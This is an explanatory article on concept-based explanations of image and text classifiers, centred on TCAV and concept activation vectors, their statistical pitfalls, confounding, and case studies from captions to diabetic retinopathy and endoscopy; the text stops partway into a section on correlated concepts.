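# Explaining neural network predictions with human-chosen concepts, and finding concepts nobody listed

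## What it means to explain a prediction with a concept

A concept-based explanation of a neural network states how much a concept influences what the network predicts. A concept is any property that people can recognise and that an input may or may not have, such as stripes, gender or the quality of a restaurant's food. Researchers want such explanations because a network can reach right answers for reasons its builders would reject. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that skin-cancer detectors can rely on pen marks or plasters on the skin, and that networks that diagnose brain disease from scans can rely on the patient's sex or on the site that recruited the patient. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal these shortcuts, because they often work on the test data too.

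### Inside a zebra classifier

A network might sort photographs into a thousand classes, one of which is "zebra". It receives each photograph as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum (commonly, replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for a photograph is that layer's *activations*. From the last list, the network computes a *class score*, or logit, for every class, and it predicts the class with the highest score.

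A *gradient* is the rate at which the zebra score changes when one of the numbers behind it changes slightly. One could estimate it for a single pixel by brightening the pixel a tiny amount, running the network again, and dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel. In practice, software computes the gradient for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network. The zebra score also depends on the activations of the layers between the pixels and the score, so one can take the gradient with respect to any layer's activations instead.

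Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a layer carries information about stripes. She runs a few dozen photographs of striped things and a few dozen random ones through the network and records the layer's activations. Then she trains a *linear classifier* on them, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the photograph "striped" if the total passes a threshold. If the classifier also correctly sorts photographs it was not trained on, the layer contains information about stripes in a form that is easy to read off. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Its weights also define a direction in the space of activations, at right angles to the boundary between striped and unstriped. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) calls this direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. The paper's test takes the gradient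 of the zebra score along the stripes direction, whereas older methods took it pixel by pixel.

### Where the evidence is, and what it is

The older methods produce a *saliency map*. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given photograph, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they computed the gradient of the class score for every pixel, kept the largest absolute value among the three colours, and drew the result as a picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches these maps but warns that they tend to be noisy.

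On a photograph of a zebra, the map might highlight the animal's flank without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, to black and white as colours, or to the outline of a horse. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that guessed people's ages. Its maps centred on the eyes for a small child, an adult of about thirty and someone over sixty. Further analysis pointed to large irises in the child and heavy wrinkles in the oldest face, which the maps alone could not show. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example with a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" would probably convince someone who saw only that map, but it looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence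 for "transverse flute".

An explanation by concepts names the property that affected a prediction, but gives up some detail about where it appears in the image. A zoologist can agree or disagree with "Stripes raise the zebra score", and the claim can cover every zebra photograph, whereas a saliency map covers only one. Unlike pixels, concepts don't come with the photograph, so people have to choose them or a method has to find them.

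### Represented, correlated, influential

People who write about concepts in networks often slide between three claims:

1. The network *represents* the concept. A probe can read it from the activations.
2. The concept *correlates* with the prediction. Inputs that have it get that prediction more often than inputs that lack it.
3. The concept *influences* the prediction. Change the concept, leave the rest of the input alone, and the output changes.

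Only influence explains why the network predicted what it did. A toy experiment by Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, shows how much influence can differ from the rest. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures of a single bar. The bars were red or green, and 60% of the horizontal bars were red, compared with 40% of the vertical ones.

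A linear classifier on the pixels can tell a bar's colour from the sign of the total red value minus the total green value, and the network's early activations are unlikely to have lost this information. Colour also correlates with the prediction. The network's average output for "horizontal" was 0.21 higher for red bars than for green. This is about what a perfect classifier would show, because with equal numbers of each orientation, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal. But when Goyal and colleagues repainted each bar in the other colour, keeping its place and width, the average effect on the output was 0.00, so the network had learned to ignore colour.

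The TCAV score for colour (the share of a class's pictures whose score would rise if their activations moved slightly along the CAV) was nonetheless 0.76. With a stronger bias in the data, 90% against 10%, repainting still had no effect, but the TCAV score was 1.0. At 99% against 1%, the network did depend on colour, with an effect of 0.58 out of a maximum of 1, but its TCAV score was the same as that of the 90% network, which didn't depend on colour.

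Statisticians call this problem *confounding*: two things occur together because of something else, and an observer mistakes one for the cause of the other. Goyal and colleagues give the example of cars and bicycles, which may correlate at 0.8 in a set of photographs because both appear on streets. If a network recognises bicycles by their wheels and frames, counting how often cars appear in the pictures it labels "bicycle" will make cars look important, but editing the cars out will show that they are not. Such edits are easy with coloured bars and hard with nearly everything else, which is why so much work on concepts goes into approximating them.

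Finding a concept in a network's representations can be similarly misleading, because the network may not need that concept for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe on the trained networks told past from present with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and it did hardly better on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In networks trained on mixed tenses, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy to 60 to 63%. Ravichander and colleagues report that even without pretrained vectors, networks encoded grammatical properties of this kind when the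 task did not require them.

Those networks were small and of an older kind, but transformers, the design behind today's language models, show the same gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read a bracket's nesting depth from the activations, but removing the part of the activations that the probes relied on had almost no effect on what the network did.

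A network can also use a concept that a probe reads poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. They ran it on a picture with two shapes and on a picture with one, then copied the activations at the position of a shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this could change the answer from one to two, even though probes read the count poorly from those positions. In the final layers, probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect. They tested only 20 pairs of artificial pictures, which is enough to show that both kinds of mismatch can occur but not how often. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

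### What a fixed list leaves out

Suppose the analyst can now measure a concept's influence perfectly, by changing that concept and nothing else. She tests stripes, grass and sky on the zebra classifier, and finds that stripes matter and sky does not. Ruling out sky is useful. But if the network also responds to a wildlife agency's watermark in the corner, her results won't show it, because she didn't test for it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) described this problem in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*: such methods test the concepts a user asks about but do not identify the important ones. More recent work has the same problem. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a system that picks its explanations from a prepared bank of phrases, and the first limitation it lists is that a concept missing from the bank cannot appear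 in an explanation.

With less than a perfect measure, the gaps in the list also spoil the scores of the concepts on it. Say the zebra score goes up by 10 points when a picture contains stripes and does not respond to grass at all. The analyst has grass on her list and has forgotten stripes. In her photographs, stripes appear in 80% of the pictures with grass and in 20% of the pictures without. The average score is then 8 points above its base level for pictures with grass and 2 points above it for the others, and she reports that grass is worth 6 points. In general, for a score that is a simple sum of effects:

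*estimated effect of the listed concept = its true effect + (effect of the missing concept × how much more often the missing concept appears when the listed one is present)*

The second term disappears only if the missing concept has no effect or is unrelated to the listed one. It can also be negative and hide a real influence, so a score of zero on this kind of measure doesn't show that a concept has no influence. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) made this argument for any number of concepts. They then deliberately withheld concepts from a simple explainer of the language model BERT, using restaurant reviews labeled for food, service, noise and ambiance. The explainer's estimates of concept effects were off by 1.10 on average when one of the four labels was withheld, and by 1.29 when two were.

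The choice of list can change an explanation beyond recognition. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene-recognition network twice by the same method, fitting a weighted sum of concept labels to its predictions. All they changed was the collection of labelled photographs. With one collection, the prediction "hockey arena" came out as a matter of goals, ice rinks and grandstands. With the other it was playthings and roads. The second collection also made dogs important for recognising cornfields, which is hard to believe of the network and easy to believe of the photographs: 12% of them contained a dog, against 0.5% in the first collection. (The two collections differ in their pictures as well as their labels, so the list cannot take all of the blame.)

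Ghorbani and colleagues argue that an analyst cannot list every concept because the space of possible concepts has no limit. Longer lists are also harder for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised about 72% of the concepts in a picture when the explanation used 8 concepts and about 57% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32.

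A more modest remedy is to measure how much the listed concepts leave unexplained. The method of Rane and colleagues attributes a share of the variation in a layer's activations to each listed concept and leaves the remainder unattributed. A large remainder may mean that the network has learned a shortcut missing from the list, or only that it stores the listed concepts in a form too non-linear for the method to detect. The analyst learns that the list may be inadequate, but not what to add to it.

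### Unlisted concepts and new ones

A concept missing from the list could be one of two kinds. One is an *unlisted* concept, which people already have but had not thought to test, and which they can readily name after seeing a few examples. When Ghorbani and colleagues had an algorithm propose concepts for a widely used image classifier, the most important one for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

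A *new* concept is a regularity that a network uses but that people have no word for or idea of. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give a likely example from Go, move 37 in the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled strong players and AlphaGo won the game, but the general idea behind the move, if there is one, remains unexplained. The evidence from chess is firmer. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from a chess program and taught them to four grandmasters.

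The border between the two kinds is not sharp. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, however cumbersome. They also warn against the opposite error of finding something in a network that resembles "sentiment", calling it sentiment, and no longer looking for how it differs from what people mean by the word. In practice, the two kinds need different checks. To confirm an unlisted concept, it may be enough to show people examples and ask what they see. With a new concept, they may see nothing in particular until someone has taught it to them, and the test is then whether they can use it.

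Three questions are therefore worth asking about any concept-based explanation. Did the researchers measure a concept's influence on the prediction by reading activations, changing them slightly, or changing the input? What did they check the measurement against, given that a wrong explanation can look as sensible as a right one? Who supplied the concepts?

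## Zebras, captions and eye disease: testing a classifier with chosen concepts

A CAV for stripes shows that a layer carries information about stripes, but not that the zebra score depends on it. Kim and colleagues devised Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to test for that dependence. They wanted it to work on a trained network without retraining, accept any concept a user could illustrate with examples, and describe a whole class of inputs rather than a single one. The test returns a number between 0 and 1. It quickly became well known. Martin (2019), in the dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning*, notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentioned it in a keynote speech that year as a step towards identifying biased systems.

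### From pictures to a direction

As with any probe, the analyst first chooses a layer, a set of pictures that clearly show the concept, and a set of random pictures. She doesn't need many pictures. In one of their tests, Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept from an image search engine. Layers in image networks usually produce a grid with many numbers at each position, so she flattens each picture's activations into one long list.

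The linear classifier that separates the two sets of lists has a flat boundary, called a *hyperplane*. The CAV is the boundary's *normal*, a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the side with the concept. Moving a picture's activations along the CAV raises the classifier's total for "striped" faster than moving them in any other direction, and moving them parallel to the boundary leaves the total unchanged.

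The example pictures alone define the concept for the method, so the choice of pictures can matter a good deal. Martin compared two sets of textures that most people would call stripes, one labelled "striped" and the other "banded". In a late layer of the image classifier Inception V3, the banded CAV gave a TCAV score of 0 for zebras. In many of the striped examples, the stripes filled the whole frame, and the linear classifier trained on these examples found stripes in only 44 of 150 zebra photographs. When Martin added one zebra photograph to the examples, the count rose to 136 and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61.

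An analyst can easily check what a CAV has picked up by sorting other pictures by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing ties. An analyst who meant "CEO" as a job would learn from the pinstripes that her examples also encode suits.

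### From a direction to a score

Write *f*(*x*) for the layer's activations on picture *x*, *h* for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score of one class, and *v* for the CAV. The *directional derivative* is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along *v*:

*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) of [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

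The limit expression describes the same experiment as brightening one pixel slightly, except that the analyst moves a whole layer's activations a tiny distance ε along the CAV. Software gets the same result from the expression on the far right by multiplying each number in ∇*h*, the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, by the matching number in *v* and adding the products.

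Kim and colleagues compute this for every picture of the class and count the positive results:

*TCAV score = (number of pictures in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures in the class)*

A score near 1 means that a small step towards stripes would raise the classifier's zebra score for nearly every zebra photograph, and a score near 0 means that it would do so for almost none.

An invented layer with only three activations illustrates the arithmetic. Two striped photographs produce (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 3), and two random ones produce (0, 3, 1) and (0, 3, 3). A linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the two groups computes 4 times the first number minus 3 times the second, and labels a photograph "striped" if the result is above 3.5. The third number varies in the same way in both groups, so its weight is zero. The weight vector (4, −3, 0) has length 5, and dividing it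 by 5 gives the CAV, *v* = (0.8, −0.6, 0). The analyst then takes the gradient of the zebra score for five photographs of zebras.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 5) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0, −2) | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1, 0) | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| 4 | (1, 2, 3) | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 |
| 5 | (3, 3, 1) | 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6 |

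Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The exception is photograph 4, where the zebra score depends more on the second activation than on the first, and a step along the CAV lowers the second.

The gradients differ between photographs because the part of the network after this layer is nonlinear. If the zebra score were a weighted sum of the layer's activations, every photograph would have the same gradient, and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

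### The same score for a strong effect and a tiny one

The score depends only on the sign of each directional derivative, not its size. Two hypothetical networks are identical up to the chosen layer, so stripes have the same CAV in both. On all five photographs, both networks put "zebra" about five points ahead of the next class. The directional derivatives are 2.0, 1.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0 in the first network, and 0.004, 0.006, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.002 in the second. Both networks have a TCAV score of 1.0, although the average derivative is 500 times larger in the first. If the response stays roughly linear, moving the activations one unit away from stripes would reduce the first network's five-point lead by an average of two points, and the second's by 0.004.

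Martin found something similar in a real network. In Inception V3's last mixed layer, 150 images of pure noise gave the same TCAV score for stripes as 150 photographs of zebras. A CAV for dots also gave the same score on zebras as a CAV for stripes. Although the scores matched, the derivatives behind them had very different distributions. Martin therefore proposed counting only derivatives above a threshold, which an analyst could set using the derivatives that meaningless CAVs produce. A threshold of 0.05 removed nearly all the noise images from the count and kept the zebra images.

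TCAV counts the signs of the derivatives because their sizes are hard to compare across layers and networks, where the scales of the activations and class scores differ. Kim and colleagues say that one could also use a measure that takes size into account. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, does this when it adapts TCAV to text, using the derivative instead of the count.

### Testing against chance

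A linear classifier will find a boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. A CAV trained on random sets means nothing, but it still has a TCAV score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train each concept's CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, halving the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple testing. They discard concepts that fail the test.

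If both sets are random, scores average about 0.5 over many CAVs, because swapping the sets reverses the CAV and flips every sign, making high and low scores equally likely. A single meaningless CAV can still score close to 0 or 1, since the gradients for a class often point in similar directions, so one run is weak evidence.

The scores vary more between runs in some layers than in others. Martin computed the striped score for zebras 100 times in each of two layers of Inception V3, combining ten sets of 50 random pictures with ten ways of choosing the training examples. In a middle layer the scores averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a later layer they averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the best-known example of the method would have failed the test there.

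Passing the test also shows only that the average score is reliably different from 0.5. The uncertainty of an average shrinks as the number of runs grows, so an analyst can make quite small differences "significant" by running the test more often. With a standard deviation of 0.28 and 500 retrainings, an average score of 0.53 would pass. *E-TCAV* (2026) trains 30 CAVs per concept and uses a threshold of 0.05. With 30 runs and the same spread, the average would have to reach about 0.61.

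Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that using more random examples makes the CAV more stable but often not the TCAV score. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Their experiments on convolutional image networks, a vision transformer, language models and models that combine images with text agreed. In most settings, though, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling. They attribute this to pictures whose directional derivatives are very close to zero. However precise the CAV becomes, its remaining variation can still flip the signs of these derivatives, which tend to flip together. Averaging over separate runs does help, since the variance then falls as the number of runs grows. They therefore recommend dividing a fixed stock of random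 pictures among several runs of modest size.

In *$\alpha$-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) recommend the opposite, using the whole stock for one good CAV. They can recommend this because they change the score. Instead of a vote of 0 or 1, each picture contributes Φ(α*S*(*x*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. A clearly positive derivative still counts as nearly 1, while one close to zero counts as about a half. The number α sets the curve's steepness, and as α grows the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

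With α = 1, the two invented networks that both scored 1.0 would score 0.95 and 0.50, but these scores depend on α. With one of the settings that Schnoor and colleagues derive, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, so a tiny positive derivative would still count as nearly 1 if the CAV were precise enough. This setting makes the score more stable, but the score still measures the derivatives' signs rather than their sizes.

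### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. CAVs for brown hair and black hair, each trained against random pictures, will be similar, because detecting hair is enough to separate either one from random pictures. Kim and colleagues address this with *relative CAVs*, for which the analyst replaces the random pictures with examples of the competing concept. The brown-hair CAV then has to capture what distinguishes brown hair from black. To compare striped, dotted and meshed textures, the analyst trains the striped CAV against a pool of dotted and meshed pictures, and trains the other two CAVs in the same way.

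A relative score measures only whether the zebra score rises when activations move from dots and meshes towards stripes, and it can change if the analyst picks different comparison concepts. Using relative scores reduces the problem of overlap between the concepts the analyst compares, but entangled directions, and directions that differ from layer to layer, remain a problem for CAVs in general.

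### Fire engines, aprons and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues first tried the method on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used in the mid-2010s. None of the concepts they tested was among the networks' class labels. As expected, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results suggested bias in the training photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the scores for ping-pong balls differed between concepts of race, consistent with an earlier finding that the class was associated with one racial group.

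For dumbbells, the researchers collected 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine and used TCAV to measure how much each concept mattered. "Arms" mattered more than the alternatives. This matched an earlier observation by engineers at Google that when they generated an image to excite a network's dumbbell response, the image showed a dumbbell with an arm attached.

The scores also varied with depth. Race had a stronger effect on the ping-pong score in layers close to the output, whereas texture affected the zebra score in earlier layers. The linear classifiers separated colours easily at every depth, but those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. In the layers where the CAVs passed, "striped" always had the highest score.

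These findings are mostly evidence that the method gives sensible answers, which may still be wrong. Nobody removed the women from the apron photographs to see whether the score fell. If women appear in most training pictures of aprons, a method that responded to correlations in the data would probably give the same result. Goyal and colleagues later showed with their coloured bars that TCAV can respond to such correlations.

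### Captions with a known error rate

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained four networks so that they could check independently what each one relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were wrong in each network's training set. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right caption in about three pictures out of ten. At 100% noise, every caption was replaced this way, so the captions were useless for identifying the picture.

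A network could learn the classes from the objects, the captions or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. Its accuracy should stay high if it had relied on the objects and drop if it had relied on the captions. They treated this accuracy as an approximate ground truth. Then they computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class, the object and the caption. They used the class's own pictures as examples of the object. For the caption, they used pictures with the words intact and all other pixels shuffled.

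For cabs, both the accuracy results and the TCAV scores indicated that all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption. Cucumbers were more informative because the networks differed. The more often the captions were wrong, the better the networks did on pictures without captions, and the higher the TCAV score for the object. Kim and colleagues describe the match between accuracy and TCAV scores as close but don't quantify it.

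This is better evidence than the fire engines, because the accuracy test does not use CAVs. But the test is fairly easy, because it only compares the importance of two concepts, and the researchers had planted one of them and built the classes around the other. It does not show whether a score such as 0.8 means anything on its own, or whether TCAV gives a low score to a concept that is correlated with the class but that the network ignores.

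### What people got from the saliency maps

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test whether saliency maps would have revealed the answer. They chose two of the four networks, those with 0% and 100% noise, and recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant did six tasks about a single network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated how important the object and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and then rated their confidence.

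Participants using the maps correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. For cabs in the network with no caption noise, they thought the caption mattered more, but the object did. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. When one kind of map led them to the right answer, the other kind did not.

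The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better with concepts. It is evidence only against two kinds of saliency map, on a task with a planted caption. A fair comparison would have given some participants a chart of TCAV scores and asked them the same questions.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, came closer to that comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were faulty because they relied on a planted signal. People who saw only the predictions gave these faulty models a median rating of 4. People who saw TCAV scores and were warned about possible planted signals gave a median of 2, and they were the only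 group to reject the faulty models. Without the warning, the median for TCAV was 3, which Adebayo and colleagues do not count as a rejection.

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the X-rays of one age group. To confirm that the networks depended on the added signal, they put it on X-rays from other age groups and kept only the networks whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time. When the researchers tested for each signal with TCAV, it detected the tag and the stripes but struggled to detect the blur.

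They also compared a faulty network with a sound one using only ordinary medical concepts, as an analyst who didn't know about the tag would. The two sets of scores were statistically indistinguishable, so the analyst could not have detected the fault from them. In these tests, TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps, which often highlighted a tag even in networks that didn't use it.

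### Grading diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable disease that damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. Doctors look for particular signs in photographs of the back of the eye to diagnose the disease and grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced). Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that predicts this grade, using the signs as concepts, and discussed the results with a specialist.

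At grade 4, the scores agreed with medical practice. They were high for the signs that doctors associate with that grade, including the retinal scars left by laser treatment, and low for an unrelated sign. At grade 1, the score for *microaneurysms* (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) was high, as it should be for mild disease. But contrary to doctors' rules, the score was also fairly high for a category of aneurysms that the paper abbreviates as HMA, which is more typical of grade 2.

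This seemed to fit a known fault in the network, which often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The specialist said she would like to tell the model to give less weight to HMA at grade 1. This is the most attractive use of the method in the paper because it lets a doctor discuss the network's errors in medical terms.

However, the result fits the known error less well than it appears to. A high TCAV score for HMA at grade 1 means that moving activations towards HMA raises the network's *grade 1* score, which alone would pull an eye towards grade 1. To explain the error, HMA would have to raise the grade 2 score by more, and the TCAV score can't show this because it ignores the size of the effect. Editing HMA out of some photographs, or retraining the network with less weight on HMA, would have been a stronger check of whether the mild cases moved back to grade 1, but Kim and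 colleagues report neither.

### Polyps and instruments

Researchers still use TCAV, and not only on photographs. *TPCAV* adapts it to networks that work with DNA, where the examples of a concept are sequences that contain a particular motif. TCAV is not widely used in medical imaging. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests this may be because users have to supply the example sets.

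In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied TCAV to endoscopy and then checked a result by changing the pictures. They trained a network to sort images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. Their concepts were polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and the instruments doctors insert during the examination. For each concept they made 20 pairs of example sets, with 45 images in every set. Polyps and instruments often appear together, so they put the same number of instruments into the positive and negative examples for polyps, and balanced polyps in the same way for instruments.

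Storås and colleagues computed the scores on 50 normal and 50 abnormal images. For polyps, the score for the abnormal class was 1 in all 20 runs, and the score for the normal class was 0. These figures are less impressive than they look, because every abnormal image in this set contained a polyp and no normal image did, so the concept coincided with the class. The choice of layer also mattered. They examined the last convolutional layer of a ResNet152. In the standard version of that design, only averaging and a weighted sum lie between this layer and the class scores, so the gradient is the same for every image and each run must score 0 or 1.

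Instruments were not significant for either class. This made medical sense, since doctors use them whether or not they find disease. But heatmaps from a different method suggested that the network associated instruments with normal images. To test this, the researchers cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into others that had none. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal ones. Some of the fall may come from tubes that covered a polyp, but both changes suggest that a tube in an image makes the network more likely to classify it as normal. In a clinic, the network could therefore miss disease in images that show a tube.

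Five experienced gastroenterologists also reviewed the explanations, and three of them liked the TCAV charts. One thought the scores could help establish whether a model responds to the right patterns, another found too little information in them, and a third wondered how they would change with a longer list of concepts. Storås and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations they tried was ready for clinical use, though developers could learn from them. They suggest that TCAV missed the instruments because the linear classifier used to find a CAV can return an incomplete or skewed estimate of a concept's direction.

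## Coloured shapes and skin lesions: when a concept direction means something else

A CAV is named after the label on its example pictures. An analyst who collects striped pictures will call the result "stripes", even if the linear classifier told them apart from the random pictures by something else that most of them share. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways the name can mislead: the CAVs for a concept may disagree between layers, a CAV may mix in other concepts, and it may depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

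Such faults are hard to prove with photographs, because nobody knows for certain what a network trained on them uses. Nicolson and colleagues therefore made a dataset called Elements with a program that draws simple shapes. Every picture contains four objects, and the program sets the colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position of each. The simpler of the two main versions has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Its 69 classes are all the pairs and triples of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", and one picture can belong to several. To recognise a striped triangle, a network has to detect stripes and a triangular shape in the same object.

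A small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures from the fuller version. Nicolson and colleagues argue that it could only do this by using colour, shape and texture as the class definitions require, so they know how each concept should score.

### One concept in two layers

Suppose that stripes have the CAV *v*₁ in an earlier layer and *v*₂ in a later one. Let *a* be the earlier layer's activations for some picture, and *f* the part of the network that turns them into the later layer's activations. The two CAVs are *layer consistent* if, for every picture,

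*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

On the left, the analyst adds stripes in the earlier layer and lets the network continue. On the right, she adds them directly in the later layer. If the results match, the two CAVs have the same effect on everything that follows.

The condition is hard to meet because *v*₂ is fixed, so adding *v*₁ has to change the later layer by the same amount for every picture. It would if networks only computed weighted sums, but they also replace negative values with zero, which makes the change depend on the starting value. Adding 2 to a value of 5 raises the result from 5 to 7, adding 2 to −1 raises it from 0 to 1, and adding 2 to −3 leaves it at 0, so no single *v*₂ matches all three changes.

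Nicolson and colleagues prove that a smooth *f* must be a linear map plus a function that repeats exactly whenever the activations move by *v*₁, as a wave does after one wavelength. This is because *f*(*a* + *v*₁) − *f*(*a*) can be constant only if *f* changes at the same rate at *a* and *a* + *v*₁. A trained network could in principle contain such a repeating function, but it would be a strange coincidence if it repeated over the same length and direction as the CAV for stripes.

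They also looked for consistent pairs in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They adjusted the later vector to make the two sides of the equation match as closely as possible, but a mismatch remained. Ordinary CAVs matched less well than these adjusted vectors, but better than random vectors.

Exact consistency is a stricter standard than TCAV needs, because two CAVs can fail the test and still give derivatives of the same sign. But some scores did contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" had a positive influence in the network's fourth layer and a negative one in its fifth, although the linear classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in both. The negative influence makes sense because a cross is never a square, but an analyst working with photographs would have no such guide. In the ResNet-50, scores from the latest layer tested suggested that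 stripes favour both "tiger" and "leopard", while scores from earlier layers suggested they matter to neither. The classifiers for stripes were over 96% accurate in all of these layers.

To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. It is 1 if every layer's TCAV score falls on the same side of the average score for random CAVs, and 0 if the layers split evenly. A split of six layers against two gives 0.5. The mean was 0.841 over 690 pairs in Elements and 0.868 over 96 pairs in the ResNet-50, so on average 92 to 93% of the layers were in the majority. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer can't tell whether a pair is one of these.

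Two contradictory scores from different layers may both be correct, because each layer may encode a different version of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match the CAVs for "car" in successive layers. The images from earlier layers were full of box-like forms with nothing recognisable as a car, while those from later layers contained whole sections of cars.

*E-TCAV* attributes much of the variation in TCAV scores to the kind of linear classifier used to fit the CAV. It recommends SignalCAV, a simpler method that in effect subtracts the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. Across five datasets and four network designs, SignalCAV made scores vary less between runs. In the four layers before the penultimate one, scores mostly differed from the penultimate layer's by less than 0.25 on average.

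That is encouraging for the end of a network, but the comparison is lenient. A single CAV in the penultimate layer can score only 0 or 1, for the same reason as in the endoscopy network. An earlier layer that scores 0.5, which suggests no influence either way, would still count as half in agreement. Several layers can also give the same wrong result if their CAVs all come from the same misleading pictures.

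### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements to see what happens when two concepts occur together. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, though triangles can also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles are red and everything red is a triangle.

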